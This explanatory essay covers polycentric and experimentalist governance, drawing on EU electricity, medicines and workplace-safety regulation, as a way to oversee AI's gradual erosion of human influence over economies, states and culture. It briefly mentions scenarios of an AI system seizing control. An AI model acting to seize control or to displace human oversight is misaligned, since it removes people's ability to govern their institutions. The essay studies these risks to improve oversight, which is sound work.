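# Experimentalist governance and the oversight of AI's effects on society

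## What is polycentric oversight, and why consider it for AI?

Polycentric governance is oversight by many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. Examples include the police forces and water suppliers of a large American metropolitan area, and the world's response to climate change through treaties, national laws, city plans and company pledges. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is similarly divided among data-protection authorities, labour ministries, media regulators, standards bodies and AI companies. Experimentalist governance is a proposal for connecting such centres through a repeating cycle of provisional goals, local discretion, reporting with peer review, and revision. The social scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin based their description of it on regulation in the European Union (EU).

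Some researchers worry that AI will slowly reduce people's influence over their own societies, without any one accident or attack that a regulator could point to. They call this gradual disempowerment. It affects so many parts of life that no existing authority covers it, which is the main reason to ask what many authorities could do about it together.

### Many centres of decision

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren set out the idea in a 1961 essay on American cities, which Ostrom (1991) reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism*. Reformers of the time complained that metropolitan areas, with their overlapping cities, counties and special districts, had "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted to merge these into one large unit, nicknamed "Gargantua". The essay argued for studying how the existing arrangement worked before condemning it. A set of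 governments is polycentric if its members are formally independent, but it works as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account, by competing, making contracts, or taking disputes to someone who can settle them. Whether they do so has to be investigated in each case, and the essay did not claim in advance that many centres are better than one.

Much of their reasoning concerns scale. Every public service has its own "public", the people it affects, which might be a neighbourhood for a playground or a whole country for national defence. A body can control a problem only if the events that make it up fall within its boundaries. Pasadena, in southern California, had severe smog but governed too small an area to deal with it effectively. Counties set up air pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state of California took on a growing role. A single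 big government, by contrast, is slow to notice the small publics inside it. The essay mentions waits of two to three years for a street or sidewalk improvement, even when the residents paid for it.

The paper also explained how separate governments might push each other to do better. From 1954, under the Lakewood Plan, newly founded cities in Los Angeles County could buy their services from the county, and some bought from neighbouring cities or private firms. The county set a price for one police car on continuous patrol, including its supporting services. A city could compare offers or do the job itself. For this to work, the service had to be measurable and information about performance had to be public. Competition also did little about harms that crossed a boundary. A town that enforces pollution rules alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each town uses the others' inaction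 to excuse its own.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) extended the idea from cities to the global environment. She recalled that her group's comparisons of American police departments had never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. She argued that climate policy should not wait for one global treaty, since households, cities and states could already act and benefit locally. The advantages she saw in having many centres included mutual monitoring and the chance to learn from others who were also proceeding by trial and error.

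She also wrote that polycentric systems are "not a panacea", and described their failures. Production can move to places with laxer rules. Unqualified consultants had certified emission cuts. Under one carbon-credit scheme, makers of refrigerant gases could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerants, and some seemed to be making the by-product to earn the credits.

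The claim about learning is the least secure part of the theory. Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018), in *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically*, observed that its proponents tend to count any diversity of approaches as an experiment, while models of how that diversity turns into learning are "scarce". Experiments can fail to produce learning for several reasons. Governments may run one to delay a decision. The people who start one often have a stake in its success, which makes its evaluation political. Others can ignore the result. Communities may also disagree about what "works best" means, and so draw different lessons from the same facts.

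Having many centres produces a variety of approaches, but somebody still has to collect the results, compare them and carry the lessons back to the people who write the rules. In climate policy, for example, each country sets its own pledge under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Sabel and Victor warned in a paper for the Stanley Foundation that the agreement could have little effect unless governments built institutions to review which policies work. But politicians are often unwilling to pay for independent evaluation in case it exposes embarrassing failures, according to Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?*

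### Gradual disempowerment

Most scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on a sudden event, such as an attack with a new weapon or an AI system seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how disaster could happen without one. It focuses on human influence, meaning the degree to which people's choices and interests determine what economic, political and cultural institutions do.

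People exert this influence partly on purpose, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the larger part may come from institutions needing people's work, taxes, votes and attention to run, and so having to serve them reasonably well. The importance of that need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

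Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, so they have less power as consumers. Their strikes also lose force. A company that would rather keep its staff in charge may be unable to, because competitors that hand more decisions to AI could work faster and more cheaply.

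States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating this dependence as a key reason states became more responsive to their populations. Their main comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, need less from their citizens and can act more independently of them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits might become similarly independent of its citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove the officers who can refuse an order. Elections could continue even as officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and implement the laws.

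Culture covers beliefs, practices, art and media. Until now every idea has needed human minds to carry it, so ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This safeguard was crude, and many harmful ideas survived it. It weakens further once AI systems produce, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, and further still if AI systems become an audience themselves.

Each step along this path can look sensible to whoever takes it, and every AI system involved may be doing what its operator asked. People might even grow richer while their share of influence falls, and ordinary economic growth figures would not show the change. We also can't rely on changes in one domain to fix problems in another. If a government replaced lost wages with payments from the wealth that AI produces, citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend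 on them for taxes, so the economic fix would weaken their political position.

The argument for this scenario rests on incentives and historical comparison, and much of its economic part depends on one disputed premise. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which would leave far less work to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. If progress stalled, the extreme outcomes would become much less likely. The partial ones would still matter, because an institution can stop needing people for one function long before AI can perform all of them.

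Gradual loss of control also calls for a different kind of oversight from sudden loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the gradual kind as a risk involving many agents, none of which causes a single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore come "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met, and testing a model before its release would miss most of this.

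A competition authority watches markets, an electoral commission watches elections and a media regulator watches broadcasters. Each may see its own part in more detail than a central AI office could, but a loss of human influence can cross the boundaries between them, much as smog drifted across Pasadena's in the 1961 essay. A firm or country that keeps people in charge while its rivals do not carries the burden alone, like a town that enforces pollution rules by itself. Dispersed authorities would need a way to pool what they see and, for some purposes, a body whose decisions bind them all.

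### Why nobody can write the final rule in advance

People often think of regulation in terms of the principal-agent model. A principal, such as a parliament, knows what it wants and instructs an agent, such as an agency or a company, to bring it about. The agent knows more about its own conduct than the principal does and may have other interests, so the principal monitors, rewards and punishes it. A limit on lead in drinking water fits the model well. The legislature sets the limit, inspectors take samples, and suppliers who exceed the limit pay a fine.

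The model assumes that the principal can state the goal well enough to recognise success. Suppose a parliament wants people to keep real influence over hiring decisions. It could require a human signature on every decision an AI system proposes. That might preserve human judgement, or it might produce a clerk who signs everything. The parliament does not know which, and the companies may not know either until they have tried it. This is strategic uncertainty, in which the parties do not know in advance which aims and methods will serve them. Closer monitoring does not solve it, because the parliament cannot tell from compliance checks whether a company that departs from its instructions is evading them or has found something better. The parliament has to learn from the people below it what its own goal should mean in practice, which reverses the flow of information in the model.

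Climate policy has the same difficulty. Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* describes problems with "a diffuse commitment to action but no clear plan for how to proceed", and finds progress on some of them, including river pollution under EU water law.

AI makes advance planning harder still, because the technology is hard to predict. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Kolt and colleagues concluded that detailed rules that try to foresee every contingency have inherent limits, and they favoured governance that adapts to new information.

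Kolt and colleagues also noticed that prominent AI frameworks contain procedures for change but do not specify what information should trigger them. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a type of AI system to its list of high-risk uses. Kolt and colleagues did not think this was necessarily a defect, since open-ended standards leave room for judgement. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn from local reports, because a report can easily have no effect if nobody has decided what kind of finding would change the rule.

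Their advice to learn from experience is in tension with their advice to act early. They wanted regulators to act on limited information because it may be too late to intervene by the time AI's effects are well understood. Border closures in a pandemic, for example, work best before anyone knows how bad the pandemic will be. Learning from experience takes time, and a harm may become hard to reverse before regulators have learned enough.

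### How the European Union makes rules

Most of the evidence on experimentalist governance comes from the EU, a union of 27 member states. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws and checks that member states apply them. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, jointly adopt most EU laws. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to achieve it in national law. A regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, applies directly in every member state. Either kind of law can empower the Commission to settle details later through delegated or implementing acts. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can object to it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, usually after a committee of member-state representatives has examined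 the draft. Kolt and colleagues list both kinds of act among the AI Act's means of adaptation, along with technical standards set by outside bodies and a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

European authorities therefore have legal means of revising their rules and many places from which to watch what AI does, but they may lack a dependable way to use what they see to revise the rules. Experimentalist governance is meant to provide one, and it has a track record in other fields. That record mostly concerns things that inspectors could count or sample, whereas it is uncertain whether anyone can measure an erosion of human influence at all. The question is whether a structured learning cycle can make scattered oversight work on a problem this slow and diffuse.

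## How does experimentalist governance work?

In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) described a pattern of rule-making in EU policy on electricity, medicines, water, pensions and many other subjects. They called it experimentalist because the people involved treat every solution as provisional and open to correction. They argued that it had developed through practice, roughly between the mid-1980s and 2000, so nobody could learn it from the EU treaties or from textbooks on the EU's formal powers.

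### The four functions

The pattern has four parts, which repeat as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies together set a framework goal, a broad and provisional aim such as "good water status", and agree on ways to measure progress towards it.
2. Local units, such as national ministries or regulators, pursue the goal as they see fit.
3. In return for this freedom, the local units report regularly on their results and take part in a peer review, which compares them with others pursuing the same goal by different means.
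4. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures, and bring in newcomers whose views they have come to see as necessary.

The freedom that local units have in the second step makes the revision in the fourth possible. Sabel and Zeitlin wanted these units to have enough room in applying a rule that they could propose changes to it. If every unit did the same thing, comparing them would teach very little.

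*Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) extended the idea beyond the EU and divided the cycle into five steps. In the extra first step, people with a stake in a problem, who broadly agree that it exists, discuss it before anyone sets a goal. They then agree on open-ended goals, leave local bodies to carry these out, collect reports for peer review, and regularly re-examine goals and practices.

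The main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which came into force in 1989. Member countries agreed that certain chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but had not agreed on how large the risk was or whether industry could find substitutes. They set a first schedule for cutting the chemicals and promised to reassess it every four years. Committees for solvents, refrigerants and fire-extinguishing agents brought together the companies that made and used them. Their working groups visited plants to look at alternative processes and ran pilot projects with new substances. Where no substitute existed, a committee could exempt an essential use or allow more time. Countries reported what they produced, imported and exported each year, and could add new substances to the list of controlled chemicals. The treaty's secretariat, with six to eight programme officers,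 pooled information and had little or no power to give orders.

Sabel and Zeitlin stressed that the four parts are functions, which many institutions can perform. A council of regulators, an expert agency or an informal forum might each compare local results. A single peer review might compare results, expose a government to criticism at home and prompt a change of goal. The existence of a formal peer review is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that these functions are being performed. EU Cohesion Policy, which funds regional development, has the formal shape of an experimentalist cycle. Yet *An institutionalist view on experimentalist governance* argues that persistent disputes about the policy's value suggest that something prevents local experience from changing it. A case in which a local report led to a changed rule would be better evidence.

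A definition this flexible also makes it easy to find experimentalism everywhere. In *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a reviewer of a later collection by Zeitlin accused him of picking the details that suited his expectations, and suggested that the experimentalist "lens" might be rose-coloured. Börzel's (2012) *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* asked how far the concept differed from existing ones. The founding texts contain no results that would settle these criticisms. Sabel and Zeitlin described the EU's institutions as their designers meant them to work, and wrote that the evidence did not allow a full assessment of their effectiveness. De Burca and colleagues did not try to evaluate success either, but they set a stricter test for the label by requiring all five steps.

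### Why peers can judge reasons

In the principal-agent model, an official accounts for their conduct by showing that they followed the rule. This doesn't work if what they learn on the job will change the rule. Sabel and Zeitlin found an alternative in a 2003 study by Nicolaides and colleagues, who treated the EU as a principal with only a vague idea of what it wanted and the national authorities as its agents. Even an authority that bent an EU law to suit itself might then discover something the EU preferred to every option it had considered.

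They concluded that a national authority should keep its discretion but not be able to use it arbitrarily. It should show how it considered the effects on others, explain its decisions adequately, and be subject to challenge in court and preferably to periodic peer review. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability, in which an authority must justify its choices to its peers and the rule itself may change as a result.

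Peers matter because a superior who has never done the job can check whether an explanation is complete and consistent, but has trouble telling whether it is true. Suppose a labour inspectorate claims that small building firms cannot keep accident records. A ministry might accept this. An inspector from another country, who gets such records from similar firms every month, can ask what the inspectorate tried and judge whether the answer makes sense. The inspector may also learn something if the firms differ in a way that those who set the common goal overlooked.

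Peer reviewers can share a profession's blind spots, and those whose own work will be reviewed next year have a reason to be lenient. De Burca and colleagues warned that outside groups might also soften their criticism to keep their access to decision-makers. Sabel and Zeitlin relied partly on publicity to counter these problems. If a government has to justify its choice in public, alongside the different choices of other governments, opposition parties and campaigners at home have better material for challenging it. Sabel and Zeitlin admitted that whether anyone uses this material depends on domestic politics, and that the process does not automatically lead to democratic outcomes.

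A rule that officials and experts can keep revising may also seem to offer poor protection to the people who depend on it. Sabel and Zeitlin addressed this objection using discrimination law. An employer that treats men and women identically can still penalise women for the career breaks that come with having children. Equal treatment then requires some accommodation, and how much is reasonable depends partly on what other employers have managed. Sabel and Zeitlin thought that peer review supervised by courts could sometimes determine what is reasonable better than courts alone. The argument is plausible for standards that nobody can define in advance. It is weaker where people need a fixed minimum, because comparison with others offers little protection if they are all getting worse.

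### The penalty default

Peer review can also fail because the units don't take it seriously. Sabel and Zeitlin accepted that, on its own, it might produce recommendations that everyone ignores, or reports that flatter their authors. Their main way to make honest participation worthwhile is the penalty default, a fallback rule the parties dislike so much that they prefer to share information and work out a better one.

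The idea comes from contract law. No contract covers everything, so courts apply default rules to fill the gaps. On the standard view, a default should match what most parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that this can be a mistake when one party knows something the other does not.

A factory that orders a spare part may know, when the seller does not, that a late delivery would halt production for a week. If the law made the seller pay for every loss, the factory could keep quiet, and the seller would not know to take special care. If the seller is liable only for foreseeable losses, the factory has to mention the danger or bear the loss itself. Once the seller knows of the danger, the two can bargain over a faster delivery or a higher price. The rule gives the factory a reason to reveal what it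 knows, so the parties can find a good arrangement themselves and the court does not have to work one out for them.

Regulators face a harder version of this problem because the information they need is scattered among many parties and changes so fast that even the best-informed party cannot rely on it. In this case, an authority announces a fallback that will apply unless the parties set up a way to vouch for what they tell each other and then act on what they know. The parties must all fear the fallback more than the compromises they would otherwise resist. Threats of trade sanctions served this purpose in the early years of the Montreal Protocol. In EU electricity regulation, the Commission periodically threatened to use its competition powers when talks stalled. As De Burca and colleagues noted, the pressure need not come from a law, since consumers can boycott a product and a country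 with a large market can refuse imports.

Sabel and Zeitlin also described a broader arrangement, the destabilization regime, which they thought was more common in the EU. In this arrangement, several pressures together make it untenable for the parties to carry on as before. These pressures might include a court ruling, an ombudsman's inquiry and an embarrassing comparison with a neighbouring country. The parties respond partly out of fear, but also because they see that plausible and better alternatives exist, which makes it harder to defend their old practice as the only possible one.

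### Does cooperation rest on the state's threat?

Political scientists explained much of this more simply, arguing that the parties cooperate because the state will legislate if they don't. They call this the "shadow of hierarchy", a term that grew out of research on how employers and unions bargain when a government can intervene. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, introduced a set of studies of whether the EU's newer methods work by themselves or need such a threat.

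Several of the studies found that new modes of governance depend on the threat of legislation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, showed that this threat had made companies in the European paper and PVC industries willing to enter voluntary environmental agreements. According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl's summary of the results, carrying out the agreements also required at least a weak threat, and monitoring by campaign groups was not enough. Stijn Smismans found a similar dependence in the EU's negotiations between employers and unions, which achieved rather little when legislators showed little interest.

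Sabel and Zeitlin accepted that some cases work this way. They gave the same negotiations between employers and unions as a clear example, because these produced binding agreements only when legislators were ready to act and both sides expected to get a better deal by negotiating it themselves. Between 1992 and the time of their paper, this had happened three times across industries and three times within single sectors.

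They disagree about what the authorities could do if the talks collapsed. Under a shadow of hierarchy, the state could step in and produce a nearly acceptable result, and the parties join in because they can calculate how to improve on it. In a destabilization regime, according to Sabel and Zeitlin, the official solution would be so unworkable that it would hurt everyone, and the threat works because the parties want to avoid that disruption. They cite the electricity case as evidence. Competition law applies after the event and one case at a time, so the Commission could use it to punish a company but not to write the detailed technical rules that a shared electricity market requires. New legislation would still have left gaps for national regulators to fill together.

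Both accounts predict a threat behind a successful agreement, so finding one does not decide between them. A better test is whether anyone already knew a workable answer. *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), a rejoinder to critics, links the spread of experimentalist methods to a shift from "ignorance" to "uncertainty". Officials are ignorant when companies know how to cut a pollutant and they do not. The critics' account fits this situation, because a threat may be enough to bring the knowledge out. Under uncertainty, the companies do not know either, and Sabel and Zeitlin's account fits. A threat can make the companies search, but to succeed they also need some way of comparing what each has tried.

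The critics have a stronger argument about power. Even an unworkable fallback needs someone with the authority to impose it, and De Burca and colleagues accepted that frequent reliance on penalty defaults keeps traditional states important in the background. Sabel and Zeitlin's version also has a credibility problem. Héritier and Lehmkuhl pointed out that companies' response to a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out. If the fallback would be a disaster for everyone, including the government that imposes it, companies may reasonably assume the government is bluffing. The threat is more credible if the fallback takes effect on a set date unless someone acts. The European Parliament used a similar device in securities law, where it insisted on an expiry date for powers it had given the Commission.

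### When the conditions are right

Sabel and Zeitlin described the conditions for experimentalist governance as quite minimal. Policymakers must face strategic uncertainty and recognise it, and power must be spread widely enough that no one can impose a solution without considering the others. Both conditions presuppose some interdependence, because a party that can get what it wants alone has no reason to report to anyone.

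These conditions make a cycle possible, but it needs more to work well. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) acknowledged that participants may be too numerous and too divided to agree on a first goal, and that one powerful player may be able to veto others' proposals even if it cannot impose its own. De Burca and colleagues hypothesized a more demanding list of conditions. Governments must be unable to write and monitor a complete set of rules, yet they must agree on basic principles. Groups outside government will normally have to help set the agenda or solve the problems. If important players are reluctant, someone must be able to threaten them with a fallback. De Burca and colleagues thought the method unlikely to thrive where the parties are fighting over who gets what, no fallback works, and a poor response would do serious and irreversible damage.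 Researchers are still studying these questions. ECPR's *Author-meets-Critics* (2024) announced a session on Bernardo Rangoni's book about experimentalist governance, where one question was when people are likely to choose non-hierarchical methods at all.

Gradual disempowerment could easily meet the first condition, uncertainty, because nobody knows how to preserve human influence over institutions that use AI. But it could then destroy the second condition, dispersed power. Once companies and governments no longer need people's cooperation, they have less to fear from any fallback people could bring about. The cycle would therefore have to start while power is still spread out.

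### A hypothetical cycle in four cities

In this invented example, four cities use AI to prepare decisions on welfare claims. The software reads each file and proposes an award or a refusal, and an official signs the decision. The cities, the national welfare ministry and groups representing claimants agree on the framework goal that officials should be able to change the result in practice.

Nobody knows how to measure this, so they start with a figure the cities already have, the number of successful appeals per 1,000 decisions. A low number should mean that officials catch the software's mistakes before they reach claimants. The ministry also sets a penalty default. Any city that stops reporting or refuses to answer its peers' questions must go back to preparing every case by hand, which none of the four has enough staff to do.

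Each city organises the work in its own way and reports after a year. City A has 3 successful appeals per 1,000 decisions, City B 9, City C 12 and City D 8. To the ministry in the capital, City A looks like the model for the others.

Managers from the other three cities visit City A to find out how it does so well, and discover that its officials have 40 seconds for each case. City A's managers explain that the software is accurate and most claims are simple. The visitors have handled such claims and know that reading a file takes several minutes, so in 40 seconds an official can only open it and press a button. The visitors also read the refusal letters, which explain so little that few claimants can see what to dispute, and City A has few successful appeals because few people appeal.

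The participants revise the measure. Each city will now report the time that officials spend on a typical case. It will also take a random sample of cases and have officials decide them afresh, without seeing the AI's proposal. The next reports look like this:

| City | Typical time per case | AI proposals that officials changed in normal work | Sampled cases in which officials, deciding without the AI, differed from it |
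|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 seconds | 1% | 9% |
| B | 7 minutes | 7% | 8% |
| C | 10 minutes | 9% | 10% |
| D | 6 minutes | 2% | 9% |

City A's officials almost never change a proposal, although they would reach a different result in 9% of cases if they decided alone. City D has nearly the same gap, which would not have been apparent from its six minutes per case. The gap does not prove that officials are giving in to the software, since they may have found a good reason in its output to agree. So the peers read some of the disputed files and ask City D how its officials work. They learn that the officials must write a justification when they reject a proposal, but not when they accept one. City C's officials record their own view before they see the proposal.

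At the next revision, the participants change the goal as well as the measure. An official should now form a view of the case before seeing the AI's proposal. City A, which is short of staff, may try another method if it explains why and reports on the same measures as everyone else.

At the start, the ministry could have set a rule by itself, such as a minimum of five minutes per case. This would have been simple to enforce and better than City A's practice, so the critics would be right that the state had a tolerable solution of its own. But City D would have met the minimum, and the participants discovered the problem there only because they had to compare and explain their results.

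### What the cycle adds to having many centres

Without the cycle, the four cities would still have been polycentric, since each would have run its own system and could have looked at the others' appeal figures. Under the Lakewood Plan, cities could compare suppliers because they could measure the service they were buying. For welfare decisions, appeal figures were the wrong measure. Cities that wanted to improve their figures might have copied City A, and competition would then have spread the worst practice.

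De Burca and colleagues agreed with Elinor Ostrom that central authorities often cannot solve complex problems without local knowledge. But in the communities she studied, which managed shared resources, this knowledge often remained unspoken, and the central organisation almost disappeared. Experimentalist governance requires local bodies to explain their choices and usually to justify their results by agreed measures. It also keeps a centre to pool the information, organise the comparison and sometimes invoke the fallback. The ministry in the example knew less about handling claims than any of the cities did, but it could make City A answer the other cities' questions.

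## How well has it worked in EU regulation?

Electricity is the best-documented test of experimentalist governance in the EU. *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) traces electricity regulation from the late 1990s to 2019 using official documents and 25 interviews. It responds to the political scientist Burkhard Eberlein, who had studied the earlier years and thought the method became less important as regulators learned what worked. Less is known about results in medicines and workplace safety, but both cases help explain why some networks learn and others don't.

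### The Florence Forum and the tariff dispute

European countries used to have closed national electricity markets, and many had a dominant company that owned both power stations and the grid. A 1996 EU directive began to open these markets. Cross-border trade then raised the questions of who should pay when power passed through one country's grid on its way to another, and who could use the scarce lines across each border.

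In 1998 the Commission set up the European Electricity Regulation Forum, known as the Florence Forum, to work on both problems. This informal body met twice a year and could not make law. It brought together national regulators, ministries, grid operators, electricity companies, traders, consumer groups and academics. Sabel and Zeitlin described in 2007 how its members compared national arrangements, such as the British and Scandinavian markets. Members also compared data on whether competitors got better access to the grid where the grid operator was separate from the companies selling power. In 2000 the national regulators formed a council, which pressed companies to justify their positions and got them to adjust some of them.

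The payment problem turned into a long dispute. Countries had charged transit fees on power crossing their grids, which discouraged trade. The Forum's members eventually agreed to replace the fees with compensation to grid operators for the costs of hosting foreign power, but they could not agree on the details. Countries that hosted a lot of power wanted to recover their costs, while trading countries wanted to keep costs low. Companies that owned grids also had different interests from new competitors that depended on those grids.

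The Commission could threaten to use competition law, and Eberlein thought this put pressure on companies because one that blocked a deal could no longer count on keeping its existing arrangement. But the deadlock ended only when the Commission proposed legislation in 2001. The resulting 2003 regulation largely wrote the Forum's voluntary agreement into law. It also created a committee of member-state representatives that could impose binding rules by a qualified majority if the Forum became deadlocked again.

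The Forum worked out the content of the solution, but it could not overcome the last objections by itself. In 2003 the Commission also set up a formal advisory network of national regulators. Legislation passed in 2009 replaced this network with an EU agency, the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER). ACER writes non-binding guidelines for new technical rules, an association of grid operators drafts the rules, and the Commission then submits them to a committee of member states. Anyone with an interest can later propose an amendment, and ACER monitors how the rules work in practice.

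### What regulators learned about crowded power lines

The clearest evidence of learning comes from the second problem, how to share out the limited lines between countries. In the late 1990s most countries used administrative methods, such as first come, first served or long-term contracts, which favoured the established companies. The Commission, the traders' association and a group of countries including Britain, Spain and the Nordic states wanted auctions. Germany, France and Italy were among those that resisted, because their large companies had much to lose. Members of the Forum pointed to auctions starting on the Spanish-French border. By 2000 a wide range of governments and companies, including Germany's, had accepted auctions in principle, and the 2003 regulation made them binding.

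This raised the question of which kind of auction to use. In an explicit auction, traders buy space on the line separately from the power they want to send through it. In an implicit auction they buy both together. Most of Europe used explicit auctions, which were simpler and could work between very different national systems. Spain and the Nordic countries preferred implicit ones, but each of their markets had a single electricity exchange. Nobody knew whether implicit auctions could work across borders with several exchanges.

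The Commission and the regulators' network organised groups of neighbouring countries to try out solutions voluntarily. France, Belgium and the Netherlands linked their markets through implicit auctions, and other regions planned to follow. Eurelectric, the association of European electricity companies, announced in 2005 that it had changed its position. The Commission had liked implicit auctions in theory but doubted they were feasible in the short term. By 2007 it supported them confidently.

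The regional auctions then had to fit together. Under "volume coupling", a shared system would calculate how much power should flow across each border, and national exchanges would set the prices. Under "price coupling", one algorithm would calculate both flows and prices for every country. Germany favoured volume coupling, which required less harmonisation, and tried it with Denmark. The trial twice failed to launch, then produced results that made no economic sense. An expert group recommended price coupling in 2009, and nobody has reopened the question since, according to Rangoni and Zeitlin. ACER estimated that price coupling brought benefits of about €1 billion a year by making much better use of cross-border lines.

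This sequence is better evidence than the €1 billion, which is an estimate by an agency with a stake in the policy. Rangoni and Zeitlin could show what people believed before a trial, what happened in it, and how their positions changed afterwards. They had no comparable market without a forum, so they could not show that a conventional regulator would have done worse. Such a regulator might also have abandoned volume coupling after the German–Danish failure. But it might have imposed explicit auctions on everyone in 2003, when they were the most popular method, which would have left fewer alternatives to learn from.

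### Does the method make itself unnecessary?

Experiments that produce answers should reduce uncertainty, and therefore the need for more experiments. Eberlein thought this was happening in electricity. Once people understood the options, they could see who would win and lose from each. He expected them to bargain harder and learn less from one another, so authorities would rely more on legislation and competition law. He expected some experimentalism to continue because new problems would arise, but he thought regulators would face them with a clearer idea of where to look for solutions.

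Rangoni and Zeitlin set out four ways in which things could develop:

- The method solves the problem, and authorities return to enforcing fixed rules.
- They return to fixed rules, find unexpected problems and go back to experimenting.
- Each solution opens a narrower question, which starts another round.
- People conclude that uncertainty will persist throughout the field, and set up permanent arrangements for revising its rules.

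They found no return to fixed rules in electricity. The auctions followed the third path, since each answer led to a more detailed question. They saw the fourth path in committees that ACER and the grid operators' association created between 2015 and 2017, and in a Commission-chaired group that considers amendments to the technical rules. Even the compensation scheme, Eberlein's main example, required a review after three years, and ACER later had to report on it annually.

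The evidence that rules are continually revised is weaker than the evidence of learning about auctions. In 2013 ACER recommended a new framework for compensation, but the Commission had still not amended the scheme when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote. They explained this by saying that the scheme worked reasonably well and involved only about €200 million a year, a small sum for the industry. Their explanation is plausible, but the case is still poor evidence that reviews change rules. Nobody had amended the new technical codes yet either. ACER's director said that it was too early and that the agency preferred to propose several amendments together.

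Zeitlin was also testing a theory he had helped create. He and Rangoni chose a demanding case, because electricity involves a lot of money and political conflict, and they did not claim that the method always renews itself. Their evidence partly fits Eberlein's view, because the choice between auctions and administrative methods stayed settled, as did the choice of price coupling. Experimentation ended on these questions but continued in the field as a whole, where new ones kept arising.

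Eberlein's warning about winners and losers also has some support. Traders can move power freely within a "bidding zone", and most zones follow national borders. Redrawing a zone could give regions of the same country different electricity prices, which governments find politically very sensitive. A 2015 regulation required regular reviews of the zones, but the traders' association judged the first review largely inconclusive. In 2019 legislators kept the reviews and gave the Commission or ACER the power to decide when governments or national regulators could not agree unanimously. Rangoni and Zeitlin describe this as giving an experimentalist procedure "more teeth", but it could equally be described as adding hierarchy where discussion had worked poorly.

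Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022) later compared electricity with banking in *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism*, asking when experimentalist governance suits a union of very different countries. They emphasised high uncertainty and interdependence, and a form of experimentalism that works through change over time. This matches electricity, where every country must now use the same algorithm but regulators can revise it.

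### Medicines and workplace safety

The European Medicines Agency, founded in 1993, coordinates scientists and officials from national drug regulators. A company that wants to sell an innovative medicine in several member states can apply to the agency. A committee of experts, nominated mainly by national governments, assesses the application with help from national agencies and a network of about 3,500 outside experts. The Commission makes the formal decision, but it usually follows the committee's advice because otherwise it has to justify itself and face a stricter procedure. After approval, national authorities report harmful side effects to a shared database.

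This arrangement allows experts from different national traditions to compare their judgements of the same drug. Sabel and Zeitlin say little about whether patients ended up safer, and their account illustrates how hard it is to identify causes. Under a separate procedure, a country could recognise another's approval of a less innovative drug, and the agency could settle disputes by binding arbitration. Very few cases reached arbitration. Daniel Kelemen thought that the threat of it persuaded governments to accept each other's approvals. Jürgen Feick thought that companies often withdrew their applications when a government objected, because they feared delay and an unfavourable decision. The small number of arbitrations is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the threat of arbitration produced cooperation or hid disagreements.

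A 2001–2004 review of the agency's rules led to changes. Patients, doctors and vets gained seats on its board, and a new group of senior national officials received the power to impose a settlement if mediation failed.

Workplace safety had a similar network with weaker results. The EU adopted a large set of safety directives between 1987 and 1992, but by mid-1994 only one member state had put all of them into national law. The Commission sent 30 formal warnings and won four court rulings, and compliance reached 95% by 1999. Ordinary enforcement had succeeded in getting the directives into national law, but the Commission did not have the staff to check what happened in workplaces.

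The EU had meanwhile created an agency in Bilbao to collect information from national contact points and spread good practice. Stijn Smismans studied the agency and found that it had little influence on the Commission's decisions. The agency's information came from national administrations, which were in effect judging themselves, and many of the contact points lacked the resources to answer its requests. One interviewee said that national representatives wanted their own country described correctly but were "hardly interested in the reports of the other Member States".

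One likely reason for the difference is that electricity regulators needed each other's cooperation. If two neighbouring countries ran incompatible auctions, both lost trade. A labour inspectorate could operate without knowing what inspectors did elsewhere.

### The ozone layer and the tuna fishery

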